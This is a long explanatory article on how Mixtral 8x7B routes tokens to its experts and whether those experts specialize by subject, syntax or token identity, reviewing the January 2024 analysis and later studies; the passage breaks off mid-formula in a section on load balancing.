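# What Mixtral's experts specialize in: the 2024 routing analysis and later tests

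## How routing works, and what experts were expected to learn before Mixtral

Mixtral 8x7B is a large language model that the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023. Like other language models, it takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and predicts the next one. Unlike most models of its time, it uses only part of its weights for each token. Each layer contains eight parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router, which picks two of them for each token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts.

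Nothing in Mixtral's design requires its experts to specialize by subject, though the word "expert" may suggest that one holds knowledge of biology, another of law, and another of computer code. When Mistral's researchers checked in January 2024, they found little sign of such specialization. Other researchers have since tested Mixtral and newer models, and they disagree about what the experts respond to. Much of that disagreement depends on what exactly a router does.

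### One token in one layer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, is a stack of layers (32 in Mixtral). At each layer, every token is represented by a hidden state, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Mixtral). The layer changes this list in two steps. First, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so after a few layers "bank" has a different hidden state in a text about rivers than in one about loans. Then a feed-forward block transforms each hidden state separately. Mixtral keeps the attention step but replaces the single feed-forward block in each layer with eight, which have the same shape but different weights.

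Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, write the output of such a layer as a weighted sum:

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ · Eᵢ(x), where G(x) = Softmax(Top2(x · W))

Here x is the token's hidden state and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. W is the router, a table of learned weights with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Multiplying x by W gives eight scores, one per expert. Top2 keeps the two highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The other six experts get a weight of exactly zero, so the computer doesn't need to run them.

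Take the token "cell" in a biology abstract, with invented scores:

| Expert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router score | 0.3 | −1.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Weight | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

Experts 2 and 5 win. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.2 about 3.32, expert 2 gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.32) = 0.69 of the weight and expert 5 the remaining 0.31. The layer's output is 0.69 · E₂(x) + 0.31 · E₅(x). Had expert 3 scored 1.1 instead of 0.4, the output would have been exactly the same, so anyone who records only the winners cannot tell a near miss from a distant loser. (Some other models apply the softmax to all the scores before dropping the losers. That changes the weights but not the choice.)

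The model adds this output to the hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer. Attention mixes in context again there, and a different router, with its own weights, scores eight different experts. Expert 2 in layer 10 and expert 2 in layer 11 share only a number, so any description of what an expert does has to include its layer. A token's full route through Mixtral is a table with 32 rows, one for each layer, and two columns, one for each chosen expert. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, illustrate such a route with the word "humanities", which is split into two tokens, "human" and "ities", each with its own route.

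Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion weights, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because only the feed-forward blocks come in eight copies. Each expert has about 176 million weights, and the 256 experts (8 in each of 32 layers) have 45 billion in total. The rest are in attention and other parts that all tokens share. A single token passes through 64 experts, so it uses about 13 billion weights, including the shared ones. All the routers together have roughly one million weights.

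The router's limited input matters for the question of specialization. The router receives one token's hidden state at a time, with no label such as "biology" and no record of which experts processed the previous token. A document's topic can therefore affect routing only to the extent that attention has already added information about it to the current token's hidden state. In the first layer, attention has been applied only once before routing.

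Second, nobody assigns subjects to experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, who brought this kind of layer to large language models in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), trained the router by back-propagation together with everything else. Later developers have mostly done the same. If an expert's output improves the prediction for some token, training raises that expert's score for similar hidden states, and the expert is then trained on more of them. Any division of labour among the experts is a by-product of predicting text. Antoine and colleagues note that the block is usually split for computational efficiency.

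### Keeping every expert in use

Shazeer and colleagues observed that their router tended to settle on the same few experts, because the favoured experts trained faster and were then chosen even more often. They addressed this with load balancing, which adds terms to the training objective that penalize uneven use. One term adds up the weights the router gives each expert over a batch of training text, takes the coefficient of variation of these sums (the standard deviation divided by the mean), squares it and multiplies it by a constant. A second term evens out the number of tokens each expert receives.

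In a model with 256 experts and no balancing, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load. Adding either or both balancing penalties reduced this to between 1.07 and 1.47 times. The model also predicted text better, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) falling from 39.8 to about 35.6. *BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) lists the practical reasons for balance: an overloaded expert can exhaust a machine's memory, the slowest expert holds up all the others, and a rarely used expert stays poorly trained. Jiang and colleagues mention balance only as a problem of spreading work across processors and describe no balancing term for Mixtral.

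Balancing sets how many tokens each expert processes but leaves open which tokens those are. If eight experts share the work evenly and every token goes to two, each expert processes a quarter of all tokens, and that quarter could in principle be all the verbs or all the legal text. Near-even overall use is therefore not evidence against specialization. But balancing does rule out some arrangements. If half the training text were code, no single expert could process all of it.

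*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shortcut for building a mixture-of-experts model from an ordinary trained model. Upcycling copies the trained model's feed-forward block into every expert, adds a router with random weights, and continues training. According to *OLMoE* (2024), Mixtral reportedly began this way. If so, its experts started out identical.

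### The original specialists

When one network learns several subtasks, progress on one tends to spoil the others. To reduce this interference, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed a set of small networks, called experts, and a gating network that decides which expert should handle each case. The gating network is the forerunner of today's router. With this design, an error changes only the weights of the responsible expert.

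They tested the mixtures on vowel recognition, using two resonance frequencies per recording for four vowels from 75 speakers. The vowels form two easily confused pairs, one of which is the vowels in "heed" and "hid". Each expert could only draw a straight line between classes. In training, one expert learned to separate the first pair while others worked on the second. The mixtures were as accurate as ordinary networks and needed about half as many passes through the data. Each mixture had four or eight experts, but in every run all except two or three ended up with almost no work, the same collapse that load balancing now prevents.

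Jacobs and colleagues got this clean division by comparing each expert separately with the whole target, a choice that bears on Mixtral. In the simplest version, the error is Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖², where d is the target, oᵢ is the output of expert i and pᵢ is its weight. The experts then compete, and one that does better than the weighted average gains responsibility for the case. The more obvious way to train such a system is to blend the experts' outputs and compare the blend with the target, which gives the error ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖². They argued against this because each expert then learns to correct whatever error the others leave, and many experts end up working on each case.

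Mixtral's formula adds two experts' outputs and doesn't require either expert to do the whole job. Only two experts can contribute at a time, but Mixtral lacks the competitive error that produced the neat specialists of 1991. That seems reason enough not to assume the 1991 result carries over.

In a companion study, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (1991), Nowlan and Hinton used ten vowels and varied the gating network's input. When it received only the sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position. When it received only the speaker's identity, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children, without being given those categories. In one typical run, a single expert took 84% of the men and another took 87% of the children, while the women were more scattered. What experts specialize in therefore depends heavily on the router's input,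 which for Mixtral is the hidden state of one token.

### What experts in language models turned out to prefer

Shazeer and colleagues examined an English-to-French translation model with 2,048 experts in its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. They ranked the tokens in a batch by the router weight for a given expert and listed the top ones with their neighbours. One expert's list was full of "researchers" and "innovation". Another's had words for speed, such as "rapidly", "swift" and "quick". A third mostly received the article "a" in phrases like "plays a critical" and "play a leading", so the routing depended on context as well as the word itself. They concluded that experts become highly specialized by syntax, meaning or both. But they showed only three of the 2,048 experts, each represented by its highest-scoring tokens, which is enough to establish that such preferences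 exist but not how common they are.

The closest precedent for the Mixtral finding comes from Lewis and colleagues. Their model, like Mixtral, was a decoder-only language model that predicts the next token. It had 128 experts, and an assignment algorithm gave each the same number of tokens during training. The tokens on any one machine tend to come from the same domain (a broad kind of text, such as news or medical papers), and splitting such a batch evenly would scatter that domain across all the experts. To make it easier for experts to specialize by subject, they shuffled tokens between machines before assigning them.

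Even so, many routing decisions seemed to follow "very local syntactic information". One expert typically processed tokens that came after words such as "year", "billion" and "tonnes", another those after forms of "to be", and another those after possessives like "his" and "their". Lewis and colleagues called these signals fairly superficial. They also noted that many other experts depended on longer context and were harder to display this way, which readers can easily miss if they see only the table.

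The most detailed study before Mixtral, *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022), found mixed evidence of specialization. The model had an encoder and a decoder, each with six expert layers of 32 experts. In training, the encoder received text with a placeholder token in place of each missing stretch, and the decoder had to produce the missing words. The researchers passed a batch through the model and inspected by hand where the tokens went. Every expert layer in the encoder had at least one expert for placeholders, and other encoder experts handled punctuation, verbs, proper names, numbers, or articles and conjunctions. The researchers said they had picked these examples from many with no clear pattern.

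They found no meaningful specialization in the decoder, either by syntax or by meaning. They supported this with one measurement, the entropy of placeholder-token routing, which is higher the more evenly those tokens spread over the experts. An even spread over 32 experts gives 3.5. The decoder layers all had an entropy of 3.4, equivalent to an even spread over about 30 experts. The encoder layers ranged from 2.2 down to 1.2, with the lowest value equivalent to an even spread over about three experts.

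This result doesn't establish a general rule about decoders. Zoph and colleagues suspected that it came from their training task, because their decoder routed tokens in smaller groups and a larger share of those tokens were placeholders, which left less variety to divide among the experts. Mixtral's training has no such placeholders, and the experts in Lewis and colleagues' decoder-only model did show preferences.

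A multilingual version of ST-MoE came closer to testing for subject specialists, since languages seem an obvious way to divide the work. The experts did not divide by language. One expert processed both "for" in English and "pour" in French. Zoph and colleagues attributed this to load balancing. Their system balanced the load within small groups of two to four text sequences, which contain one language or a few at most, so every expert had to receive tokens from every language. Balancing over the whole batch instead usually made both the balance and the model worse. They also asked why models without learned routing appear to perform well. If random routing comes close to learned routing, then specialization that people can name may not be what makes these models work.

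### Domain experts by design

At least one model had real subject specialists before Mixtral, because its builders had assigned each expert a subject. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues trained language models on eight domains, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews, with one expert per domain in every layer. During training, each document's domain label determined the expert, without a learned router, so every token in a court opinion, even "the" or a comma, went to the legal expert.

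| | DEMix | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the expert in training | Label of the document | Learned router |
| Unit of routing | Whole sequence | One token at one layer |
| Experts per token in each layer | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The arrangement worked well in small models. With 125 million parameters per processor, DEMix had an average perplexity of 18.4 on the training domains, against 19.9 for an ordinary model trained on the same mix of data. At 1.3 billion the advantage was gone (13.8 for DEMix against 13.6), though combining several experts at test time lowered DEMix's perplexity to 13.4. The more distinctive gain was modularity, since Gururangan and colleagues could add an expert for a new domain without disturbing the old ones, or remove one to restrict the model's access to unwanted material.

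This is roughly what interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, hoped learned routing would give them without extra work. In an ordinary model, every weight helps process every token, so there is no obvious place to start. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that in a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can look at the indices of the chosen experts, which are just a few whole numbers, instead of trying to interpret what may be trillions of weights. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the expectation that one expert would handle medical text, another mathematics, and others storytelling or translating Romance languages. Such a model would already be divided into parts with recognizable jobs, and people could inspect the medical part, or switch it off, without first having to find it.

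The same review describes LIMoE, a model for images and text in which some experts specialized in plants, eyes, wheels or door handles. Before 2024, there was less evidence of specialization in language models. Researchers had found experts for word classes and short phrases, mostly in hand-picked examples, and had found no division by language where they looked for one. The review also cautions that a list of the tokens sent to an expert is a crude way to identify its specialty. By the time a token reaches the router, its hidden state carries information from the surrounding text, so an expert that responds to that context may appear from its token list to have no specialty.

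## Mixtral's own routing analysis, January 2024

*Mixtral of Experts* includes only about a page on the experts' specialization, which Jiang and colleagues described as "a small analysis". They reported that each expert's share of the tokens barely changes with the subject of the text, that the choice of expert seems to follow syntax, and that neighbouring tokens often go to the same expert. They measured the first and third of these, but supported the syntax claim only with a few text samples coloured by expert.

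### Expert shares by subject

Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialize by subject by running Mixtral on text from eight sources in The Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection. The sources included ArXiv (scientific papers in the typesetting language LaTeX), PubMed Abstracts (biology and medicine), PhilPapers (philosophy), Github (computer code) and DM Mathematics (machine-generated exercises). For each source, they counted how often the router selected each expert, as either first or second choice, at layers 0, 15 and 31 (the first, a middle one and the last). If the router spread its selections evenly, each of the eight experts would get 12.5% of them.

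Jiang and colleagues were surprised to find that, at all three layers, each expert's share was very similar for ArXiv, PubMed Abstracts and PhilPapers. They found no biology expert, which would have had a much larger share in PubMed Abstracts than elsewhere.

DM Mathematics was the one exception, with a marginally different distribution. Jiang and colleagues thought this was probably because the exercises are synthetic and cover only a small part of natural language. The difference was clearest at the first and last layers, where, they noted, the hidden states correlate strongly with the input and output embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for individual tokens). Their explanation seems right, though incomplete. ArXiv also contains much mathematics, yet its distribution resembled that of philosophy papers, so the subject itself is probably not what set the exercises apart.

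A reader comparing bars in the charts could easily overlook a small specialty. Suppose that technical terms make up 10% of the tokens in biology abstracts, that all of them have expert 3 as first choice, and that the other tokens spread evenly across the eight experts. Expert 3 then gets 10% plus an eighth of the remaining 90%, or about 21% of first choices, which is easy to distinguish from the 12.5% it would get under an even split. If technical terms make up only 2% of the tokens, its share is about 14%. Jiang and colleagues judged the similarity from bar charts and gave no measure of distance between them. Lasy and colleagues repeated the test with a numerical measure on a newer model in 2026 and also found little spread for most pairs of expert and source.

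### What equal shares can hide

Even exactly equal shares would not show that the router ignores the subject. Imagine a layer with two experts, A and B, that sends each token to one of them. The model reads legal and medical text, and each kind of text is half nouns and half verbs. The router works like this:

| | Legal text | Medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | Expert A | Expert B |
| Verbs | Expert B | Expert A |

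Experts A and B each get half of the legal tokens and half of the medical tokens, so a chart of expert shares would look identical for the two domains. But for any given noun, the domain determines the expert. The domain alone carries zero bits of information about the expert, but once the word class is known, it carries the one bit needed to identify the expert.

A test by word class alone would also fail, since each expert gets half of all nouns. So equal shares across domains don't show, by elimination, that the experts specialize in syntax. A test has to look at domain and word class together.

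Nothing in the architecture prevents this swap, although a perfect one is contrived. The router only takes weighted sums of the hidden state, so no choice of router weights would produce the swap if the hidden state held only one number for legal or medical and another for noun or verb. But a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can also represent "medical noun" directly, and words like "tumour" and "plaintiff" have different embeddings from the start.

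It is much easier to believe a looser version, in which each expert might take a few narrow kinds of token from every domain, with totals that come out about even. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert's share of tokens will stay roughly constant across the sources in The Pile if its narrow categories are spread roughly in proportion over them. The charts are therefore strong evidence against broad topic experts, at least at the three layers shown, but they don't rule out the subject affecting routing in finer ways.

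### The coloured samples behind the syntax claim

Jiang and colleagues printed short passages of Python code, mathematics and English, and coloured each token by its first-choice expert. They noted that words such as "self" in Python and "Question" in English often go through the same expert, even though they involve multiple tokens. In code, indentation tokens always go to the same experts, particularly at the first and last layers. They concluded that expert selection "appears to be more aligned with the syntax rather than the domain".

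"Mixtral of Experts" illustrates the pattern with passages but gives no statistic for it. The paper does not count how often "self" goes to its usual expert, or compare that with how often an arbitrary word does. Like the hand-picked experts in earlier studies, the passages do not show how much of the routing the pattern explains.

The examples can also be explained more simply by a router that responds only to token IDs (each token's entry in the model's vocabulary). "Self" is the same word each time, and indentation consists of a few tokens that recur constantly, so such a router would send them to the same place each time. The pattern is strongest at the first and last layers, where the hidden states are closest to individual tokens, and this fits the simpler explanation at least as well. The evidence for syntax would be better if different words in the same grammatical role shared an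 expert, or if one word, such as "run", changed experts when it changed from noun to verb. Antoine and colleagues later measured routing by part of speech.

The indentation example is also hard to reconcile with the charts of expert shares. Code has far more indentation than philosophy papers, so experts that always receive indentation should receive a larger share of the tokens in Github text, yet Jiang and colleagues noted a difference only for DM Mathematics. The effect may have been too small to stand out, or those experts may receive fewer tokens of other kinds when the text is code, which would be a partial version of the swap in the legal and medical example.

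### How often neighbouring tokens share an expert

The best-documented finding is about consecutive tokens. Jiang and colleagues compared the experts chosen for each token with those chosen for the next token at the same layer, and counted repetitions in two ways. The first-choice figure is the percentage of cases in which both tokens have the same top-scoring expert. The either-choice figure is the percentage in which the tokens share at least one of their two experts.

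| Source | Layer 0, first choice | Layer 0, either choice | Layer 15, first choice | Layer 15, either choice | Layer 31, first choice | Layer 31, either choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 12.5 | 46.4 | 12.5 | 46.4 | 12.5 | 46.4 |
| Wikipedia | 14.4 | 49.8 | 23.6 | 62.1 | 25.3 | 51.8 |
| Gutenberg (books) | 13.9 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 63.1 | 26.3 | 52.2 |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 13.6 | 48.2 | 27.2 | 64.6 | 23.6 | 53.6 |
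| PhilPapers | 13.6 | 46.9 | 25.3 | 61.9 | 22.1 | 51.3 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 14.2 | 48.6 | 24.6 | 61.6 | 22.0 | 51.8 |
| ArXiv | 14.0 | 46.5 | 27.9 | 62.3 | 22.7 | 52.9 |
| Github | 14.9 | 49.9 | 28.1 | 66.9 | 19.7 | 49.2 |
| DM Mathematics | 14.1 | 44.9 | 28.4 | 67.0 | 19.7 | 44.5 |

If routing were random, the second token's first-choice expert would match the first token's one time in eight. Eight experts can form 28 pairs, and 15 of these contain neither of the first token's two experts. The probability that the two tokens share at least one expert is therefore 1 − 15/28 = 13/28, or 46.4%.

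At layer 0, the first-choice figures are between 13.6% and 14.9%, slightly above chance. At layer 15, they are between 23.6% and 28.4%, about twice chance. At layer 31, they fall to between 19.7% and 26.3%.

### What counts as chance

The 12.5% chance level holds only if the model uses all eight experts equally often. If it doesn't, two tokens will match more often even when neither influences the other. The probability that both have expert i is the square of that expert's share, so the chance level is the sum of the squared shares. If one expert takes 20% of first choices, two take 15% each and the other five take 10% each, the sum is 0.04 + 2 × 0.0225 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.135, or 13.5%. The average at layer 0 over the eight sources is 14.1%, so mild unevenness could explain much of the small excess there.

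Uneven use of the experts could not plausibly explain the layer 15 result. The chance level would reach 25% only if use were very uneven, for example if four experts shared all the first choices equally and the other four received none, or if one expert took about 46% and the other seven about 8% each. Measured use of Mixtral's experts is far more even when averaged over varied text. *Fiddler* (2024), which describes a system for running Mixtral on machines with little GPU memory, includes counts for all 256 experts on a sample of chatbot conversations. Average use was 71% of the busiest expert's, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A spread of that size raises the chance level, averaged over layers, to only about 12.7%.

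Narrower text gives more uneven use. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two busiest experts in a Mixtral layer typically take over half of all assignments, according to *HELLoRA* (2026). If they take a quarter each and the other six divide the rest evenly, the chance level is 16.7%, still well below every figure for layer 15. (Both sets of counts seem to combine first and second choices, so they are only a rough guide to first choices alone.)

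A harder objection is that individual documents may favour different experts. Neighbouring tokens would then often go to the same expert simply because they come from the same document, regardless of word order. Averaging over thousands of documents would hide these preferences, so the expert shares for a whole source could still look even.

Lin, He and Chen (2025) offer a little evidence for this in *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading*, which traced Mixtral's experts through a reply of about 50 words. They found that the uneven use of experts was much stronger than the tendency of neighbouring tokens to use the same expert. Popular experts kept coming back, but often with gaps, so the researchers suspected that the wider context may influence the choice more than the adjacent token does. One short reply isn't enough to settle the matter. A suitable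 control would be to shuffle the recorded expert choices within each document and count the repetitions again, but Jiang and colleagues compared their figures only with uniform random choice.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how strong this tendency appears. Suram (2026), in *Cacheable by Design?*, measured it in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model whose router picks eight of 128 experts. An expert used for one token was used for the next 44.4% of the time, twice the chance level of 22.3%. If all experts had been used equally often, the chance level would have been 8/128, or 6.3%, and 44.4% would have looked like seven times chance. *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading* reports that models also differ in how strongly neighbouring tokens share experts.

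The either-choice figures need even more care, because the 46.4% chance level assumes that all 28 pairs of experts are equally common. If Mixtral used only four non-overlapping pairs, each equally often, every expert would handle an equal share of tokens, but two unrelated tokens would have an expert in common only 25% of the time. This may matter for DM Mathematics, whose either-choice figures at layers 0 and 31 (44.9% and 44.5%) are below 46.4%, although its first-choice figure at layer 31 is well above chance. The first-choice figures are easier to interpret and provide most of the evidence for the finding.

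### Repetition is not evidence of syntax

The repetition does not support the syntax claim, because neighbouring words usually differ in word class. The words in "The patient received a small dose" are article, noun, verb, article, adjective and noun. A router with one expert for each word class would never select the same expert twice in a row in this sentence, so its repetition rate would be below chance.

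The two patterns also peak at different layers. Jiang and colleagues saw the alignment with syntax mostly at the first and last layers. Repetition is close to chance at the first layer and, of the three layers in the table, highest at the middle one. If syntax caused the repetition, the two would probably rise together.

Repetition at layer 15 suggests instead that neighbouring tokens have something in common. They may be pieces of one word, parts of one phrase or line of code, or words from a passage on one subject. By the middle of the network, attention has mixed context into the hidden states many times, so those of neighbouring tokens may have become more alike. The counts don't show which of these explanations is right. If a shared subject causes the repetition, then subject does influence routing, which the expert shares don't rule out.

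### Caching and processor load

Large installations often place different experts on different processors and send each token to the processor that holds its expert. Jiang and colleagues concluded that when many consecutive tokens need the same expert, its processor can receive more work than it can handle.

Eliseev and Mazur (2023), in *Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading*, had already used repeated selection of the same experts to run Mixtral on gaming computers and free cloud machines, whose graphics processors cannot hold all the experts in memory. They noticed that some experts stay active for two to four tokens in a row. Their program keeps the two or four most recently used experts of each layer on the graphics processor and fetches any others from slower memory when the router selects them. On a free cloud machine, with the experts' weights compressed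 to fewer than three bits each on average, this cache raised the speed from 1.17 to 1.57 tokens per second.

Most of such a cache's hits don't depend on repetition, because a cache that holds four of the eight experts would contain the one needed half the time even if the router chose at random. Skliar, van Rozendaal and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Cache-Conditional Experts for Efficient Mobile Device Inference*, measured a hit rate of 60% for Mixtral on Wikipedia text, and an expert stayed in the cache for only about five tokens on average. In the short reply that Lin and colleagues traced, the hit rate was 58.2%. A cache that kept the most frequently used experts instead of the most recently used ones did slightly better, at 59.8%.

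## Retests on Mixtral and the search for an explanation, 2024 to early 2025

Jiang and colleagues analysed only their own model, so readers could not tell whether an even split of tokens among experts was normal for a mixture-of-experts model or peculiar to Mixtral. During 2024, several research groups used similar counts to compare Mixtral with other models. By most measures, Mixtral's experts were among the least specialized.

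### Routing by token ID

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a family of open models from scratch and then examined what the models' experts had specialized in. Their main model has 32 experts in each expert layer, and the router picks two for each token.

The domain of the text had little effect on routing. One expert was slightly more active on code and another on books, but most showed no difference. The programming language also mattered little, whether it was Python, Java or a rare one such as Blitzmax. Routing differed more between human languages. Chinese text went more often to experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean text went more often to expert 14.

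Xue and colleagues suspected that token IDs explained this, since different languages mostly use different vocabulary entries. They plotted the routing of individual tokens and found that each went overwhelmingly to a few experts. This was true of "ed" in both "preferred" and "led", and of "an" both as an article and as part of "another". Related words also went to the same expert, with "can", "will" and "would" at expert 31 and "have", "has" and "had" at expert 30. Expert 21, which had a slight preference for code, favoured the equals sign and the line break. Xue and colleagues concluded that the router follows the token ID regardless of context, which other researchers disputed in 2026.

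They then made the same plots for two other models. DeepSeek-MoE, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the same strong token preferences, but Mixtral did not. In these plots, Mixtral does not route much by either token or topic, which complicates the usual summary of the January 2024 analysis, that it routes by token and not by topic.

The result doesn't quite contradict the examples of "self" and Python indentation. A few very common tokens can regularly go to the same experts even if most tokens don't. Jiang and colleagues also saw the pattern mainly at the first and last layers, whereas Xue and colleagues plotted the third expert layer by default. For Mixtral, Xue and colleagues plotted only a few tokens and gave no summary statistic.

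### Two measures of specialization

*OLMoE* supplies numerical definitions and applies them to Mixtral as well as to its own model, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from scratch. The OLMoE model has 64 small experts per layer and uses eight for each token. The first measure is domain specialization:

domain specialization of expert E for domain D = (tokens from D that E processes) / (all tokens from D)

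If tokens were spread evenly across experts, each OLMoE expert would process 8/64, or 12.5%, of any domain's tokens, and each Mixtral expert 2/8, or 25%. A value of 100% means that every token from the domain passes through the expert, though the expert may also process many tokens from other domains.

Many OLMoE experts were far from the chance level of 12.5%. One expert in the first layer processed nearly all tokens from ArXiv, while routing was much more even on C4, a broad collection of web pages. Mixtral's experts stayed close to their chance level of 25% for every domain and at every layer examined. This comparison with a clear chance level confirms the original charts.

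The second measure, vocabulary specialization, uses token IDs instead of domains. It is the share of a token's occurrences that go to a given expert. In OLMoE's layer 7, counting only each token's first-choice expert, one expert received 98% of "Jesus" and 80% of "Quran". Another received 91% of "brother" and 72% of "father", and a third received 90% or more of "Iran", "Saudi" and "Lebanon". Mixtral's vocabulary specialization was weaker than OLMoE's.

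*OLMoE* also applies this measure to the token the model is about to predict. In later layers, the choice of expert was more closely related to the predicted token than to the input token. A test based only on input tokens can therefore miss part of what the router responds to.

Domain and vocabulary preferences overlap because each domain has its own mix of words. The expert for family words was among the three busiest in its layer on books, where such words are common. Another expert favoured units and measurements, which are common in scientific papers. So an expert can look like a domain specialist when it only responds to words that are frequent in that domain.

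### Word classes

Antoine and colleagues statistically tested the claim that Mixtral's routing follows syntax. They ran six models on 5,000 random English sentences, about 116,000 tokens, in which every word was already labeled by word class. Each token took the label of its word, so "human" and "ities", the two pieces of "humanities", both counted as nouns.

For each layer and word class, they calculated what share of the class went to the busiest experts, counting as many experts as the model uses per token (two for Mixtral). They then averaged these shares over layers and 13 word classes. In Mixtral, the busiest two experts received 50.2% of a class on average, about twice the 25% expected from an even split.

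| Model | Experts per token | Even split | Measured share | Progress from even split to full concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25.0% | 50.2% | 34% |
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 25.0% | 51.9% | 36% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 48.5% | 41% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 48.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 6 of 64 | 9.4% | 43.6% | 38% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 6.7% | 38.9% | 34% |

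Mixtral comes last of the six models, at 25 percentage points above an even split, against 36 for OLMoE. But a model that starts from 25% has less room to rise. To allow for this, the last column divides each model's excess by the largest excess it could have, which puts the six models much closer together.

An expert's workload also limits how much it can specialize. Punctuation makes up about 10% of the tokens in these sentences, so an expert that processes a quarter of all tokens cannot be devoted to punctuation, because more than half of its tokens must be something else. Antoine and colleagues also measured how far each expert's mix of word classes departs from the mix in the whole text. Among the models' most specialized experts, those in Mixtral and DBRX departed least. These are the two models whose experts each process a quarter of the tokens on average. Part of Mixtral's weak specialization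 may therefore come from having a few large experts.

To test how well a token's whole route predicts its word class, they trained a small neural network to guess the class from the 64 expert choices Mixtral makes for that token. The network was right 84% of the time. Always guessing "noun", the most common class, would have been right 18% of the time, so the routes do carry information about word class.

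However, this need not be information about syntax. A router that responded only to token IDs would send every "the" along the same route, and the classifier could learn that this route means "determiner" without using any grammatical information. Looking up each word's most common class, without context, gives 91% accuracy, so word identity alone could account for the classifier's 84%. Antoine and colleagues considered their task harder because the classifier never sees the word. But the router receives a hidden state that contains information about the word, and its choices can reveal some of that information to the classifier.

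They also split the data into training and test sets by token, so the same word could appear in both sets, and pieces of a single word could be split between them. A stricter test would hold out whole words.

The results for separate word classes also fit the simpler explanation. Among the 13 classes, concentration in Mixtral was highest for punctuation (63%), interjections (57%), conjunctions (55%) and determiners (55%), which consist largely of a few common tokens. It was lowest for adverbs (41%), proper nouns (42%), and adjectives and verbs (both 43%), which contain many different words. Even these lower figures are well above 25%, which could be due to shared meaning or to a handful of frequent words.

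### Copies of an earlier model

Xue and colleagues and *OLMoE* both suggest that Mixtral's experts specialize weakly because the model was upcycled from Mistral 7B, the company's earlier ordinary model. They rely on the same 2023 post by the researcher Tianle Cai, so they don't provide independent evidence.

In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of copying in the weights. They treated each expert's weights as a long list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for long, unrelated lists. Mixtral's experts had an average similarity of about 0.3 to one another and about 0.6 to the matching block in Mistral 7B. In DeepSeek-MoE and xAI's Grok-1, both trained from scratch, the similarity between experts was close to zero.

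The figures for Mixtral are consistent with each other. If each expert has a similarity of 0.6 to a common ancestor and has otherwise changed in its own direction, two experts should have a similarity of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to each other.

The order of the neurons is even stronger evidence that Mixtral's experts had a common starting point, because it matches across experts in a way that is hard to explain otherwise. A feed-forward block works the same if its neurons change places, so two blocks trained separately have no reason to put similar neurons in the same positions. Lo and colleagues rearranged the neurons of one expert to match those of another as closely as possible. For Mixtral, the best arrangement was close to the existing one and barely raised the similarity. For DeepSeek-MoE and Grok-1, the best arrangement bore no relation to the existing order, and the similarity stayed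 around 0.01 even after the rearrangement.

Lo and colleagues still presented upcycling as a conjecture, because Mixtral's training method "has not been publicly announced". The weights make copying likely, but that doesn't establish that copying caused the weak specialization. There are two accounts of how it could have.

According to *OLMoE*, experts that start from the same solution may never move far from it, and so remain partly redundant. Xue and colleagues proposed instead that the router's early training matters. In a model trained from scratch, the router starts learning before the hidden states contain much beyond the token's identity, so it settles into routing by token ID. In an upcycled model, the hidden states already represent context when the router starts to learn.

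There is good evidence that routing settles early. Xue and colleagues found almost the same token preferences in checkpoints from different stages of training, even after changing the training data and task. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of OLMoE's expert choices already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. But early settling would explain only why Mixtral lacks strong token preferences, since a router that starts with information about context could just as well have learned to separate topics.

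Weight similarity is also an unreliable guide to what experts do. When Lo and colleagues ran all of Grok-1's experts on the same short text, the outputs were very similar, although the experts' weights had almost nothing in common. And upcycling does not always lead to weak specialization. *OLMoE* describes Alibaba's Qwen mixture-of-experts models as upcycled too, though with random noise added to the copied blocks. In the word-class study, Qwen1.5-MoE had the experts whose mix of word classes differed most from the text's.

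### Balancing within small batches

The other explanation concerns load balancing, and specifically how much text the training system looks at when it checks the balance. A common form of the penalty is:

penalty = N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

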